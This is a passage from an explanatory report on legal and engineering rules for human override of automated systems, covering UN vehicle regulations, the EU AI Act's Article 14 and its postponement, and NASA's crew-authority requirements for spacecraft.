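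The convention's members have since loosened it. An amendment in force since March 2016 accepts systems that influence driving if they meet international vehicle rules, even if the driver can't override them. Other systems qualify if the driver can override them or switch them off. Another amendment, in force since July 2022, lets an automated driving system meet the requirement for a driver if it complies with national law.

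The United Nations vehicle rules still mostly favour the driver:

- *Emergency braking.* Regulation 152, for cars and vans, requires a way for the driver to interrupt the braking, for example by flooring the accelerator or using the indicator.
- *Steering assistance.* Under Regulation 79, the driver must be able to override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.
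- *Automated lane keeping.* Regulation 157 normally lets the driver take back control by steering, braking or accelerating. But the system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

The lane-keeping rule permits hard protection in a situation much like the one where drivers in the simulator liked it least. Unlike in the simulator, the car is driving itself when the driver intervenes, so the driver has already handed over control.

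The United States does not belong to the 1968 convention and sets its own vehicle standards. The technology that Congress ordered for impaired drivers would go much further than these rules, because it would not serve its purpose if the driver could cancel it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

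These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services;
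- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products under the EU safety laws listed in one section of the act.

The amending law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern many of the machines discussed here. The act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the amendment moved machinery into the same group.

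Even where Article 14 applies, it may not give the operator the last word. A hospital could assign a manager to oversee its system, while the nurse at the bedside has no power to override it. The stop button also requires a safe state in which the system can stop. A program that screens job applications has such a state, but a machine keeping a patient alive may not.

### NASA's rules for spacecraft

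NASA's human-rating standard, which sets safety requirements for spacecraft that carry people, makes the crew's authority conditional. The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, when switching to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, and choosing among options offered by the guidance software doesn't meet this requirement.

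NASA makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch. The forces and heat on the rocket leave so little room for error that a crew steering by hand could only follow the automatic guidance.

Time also limits the crew's authority during launch. If the spacecraft detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, it must start an abort without asking anyone, because a human decision would take too long. The crew and ground controllers must be able to start one too, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. Letting any of the three start an abort makes sense because missing a real failure would usually be worse than aborting needlessly.

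The standard also requires a spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophe, even after a system has failed. *HR-39*, NASA's guidance on autonomous operation, adds that critical functions must be able to make themselves safe if the crew is absent or incapacitated.

Somebody still has to judge when a change to manual control would be catastrophic, and NASA gives that task to each programme and its independent safety and engineering authorities. They agree before the flight on how to apply the rule, so they may have decided years earlier whether an astronaut can take manual control.
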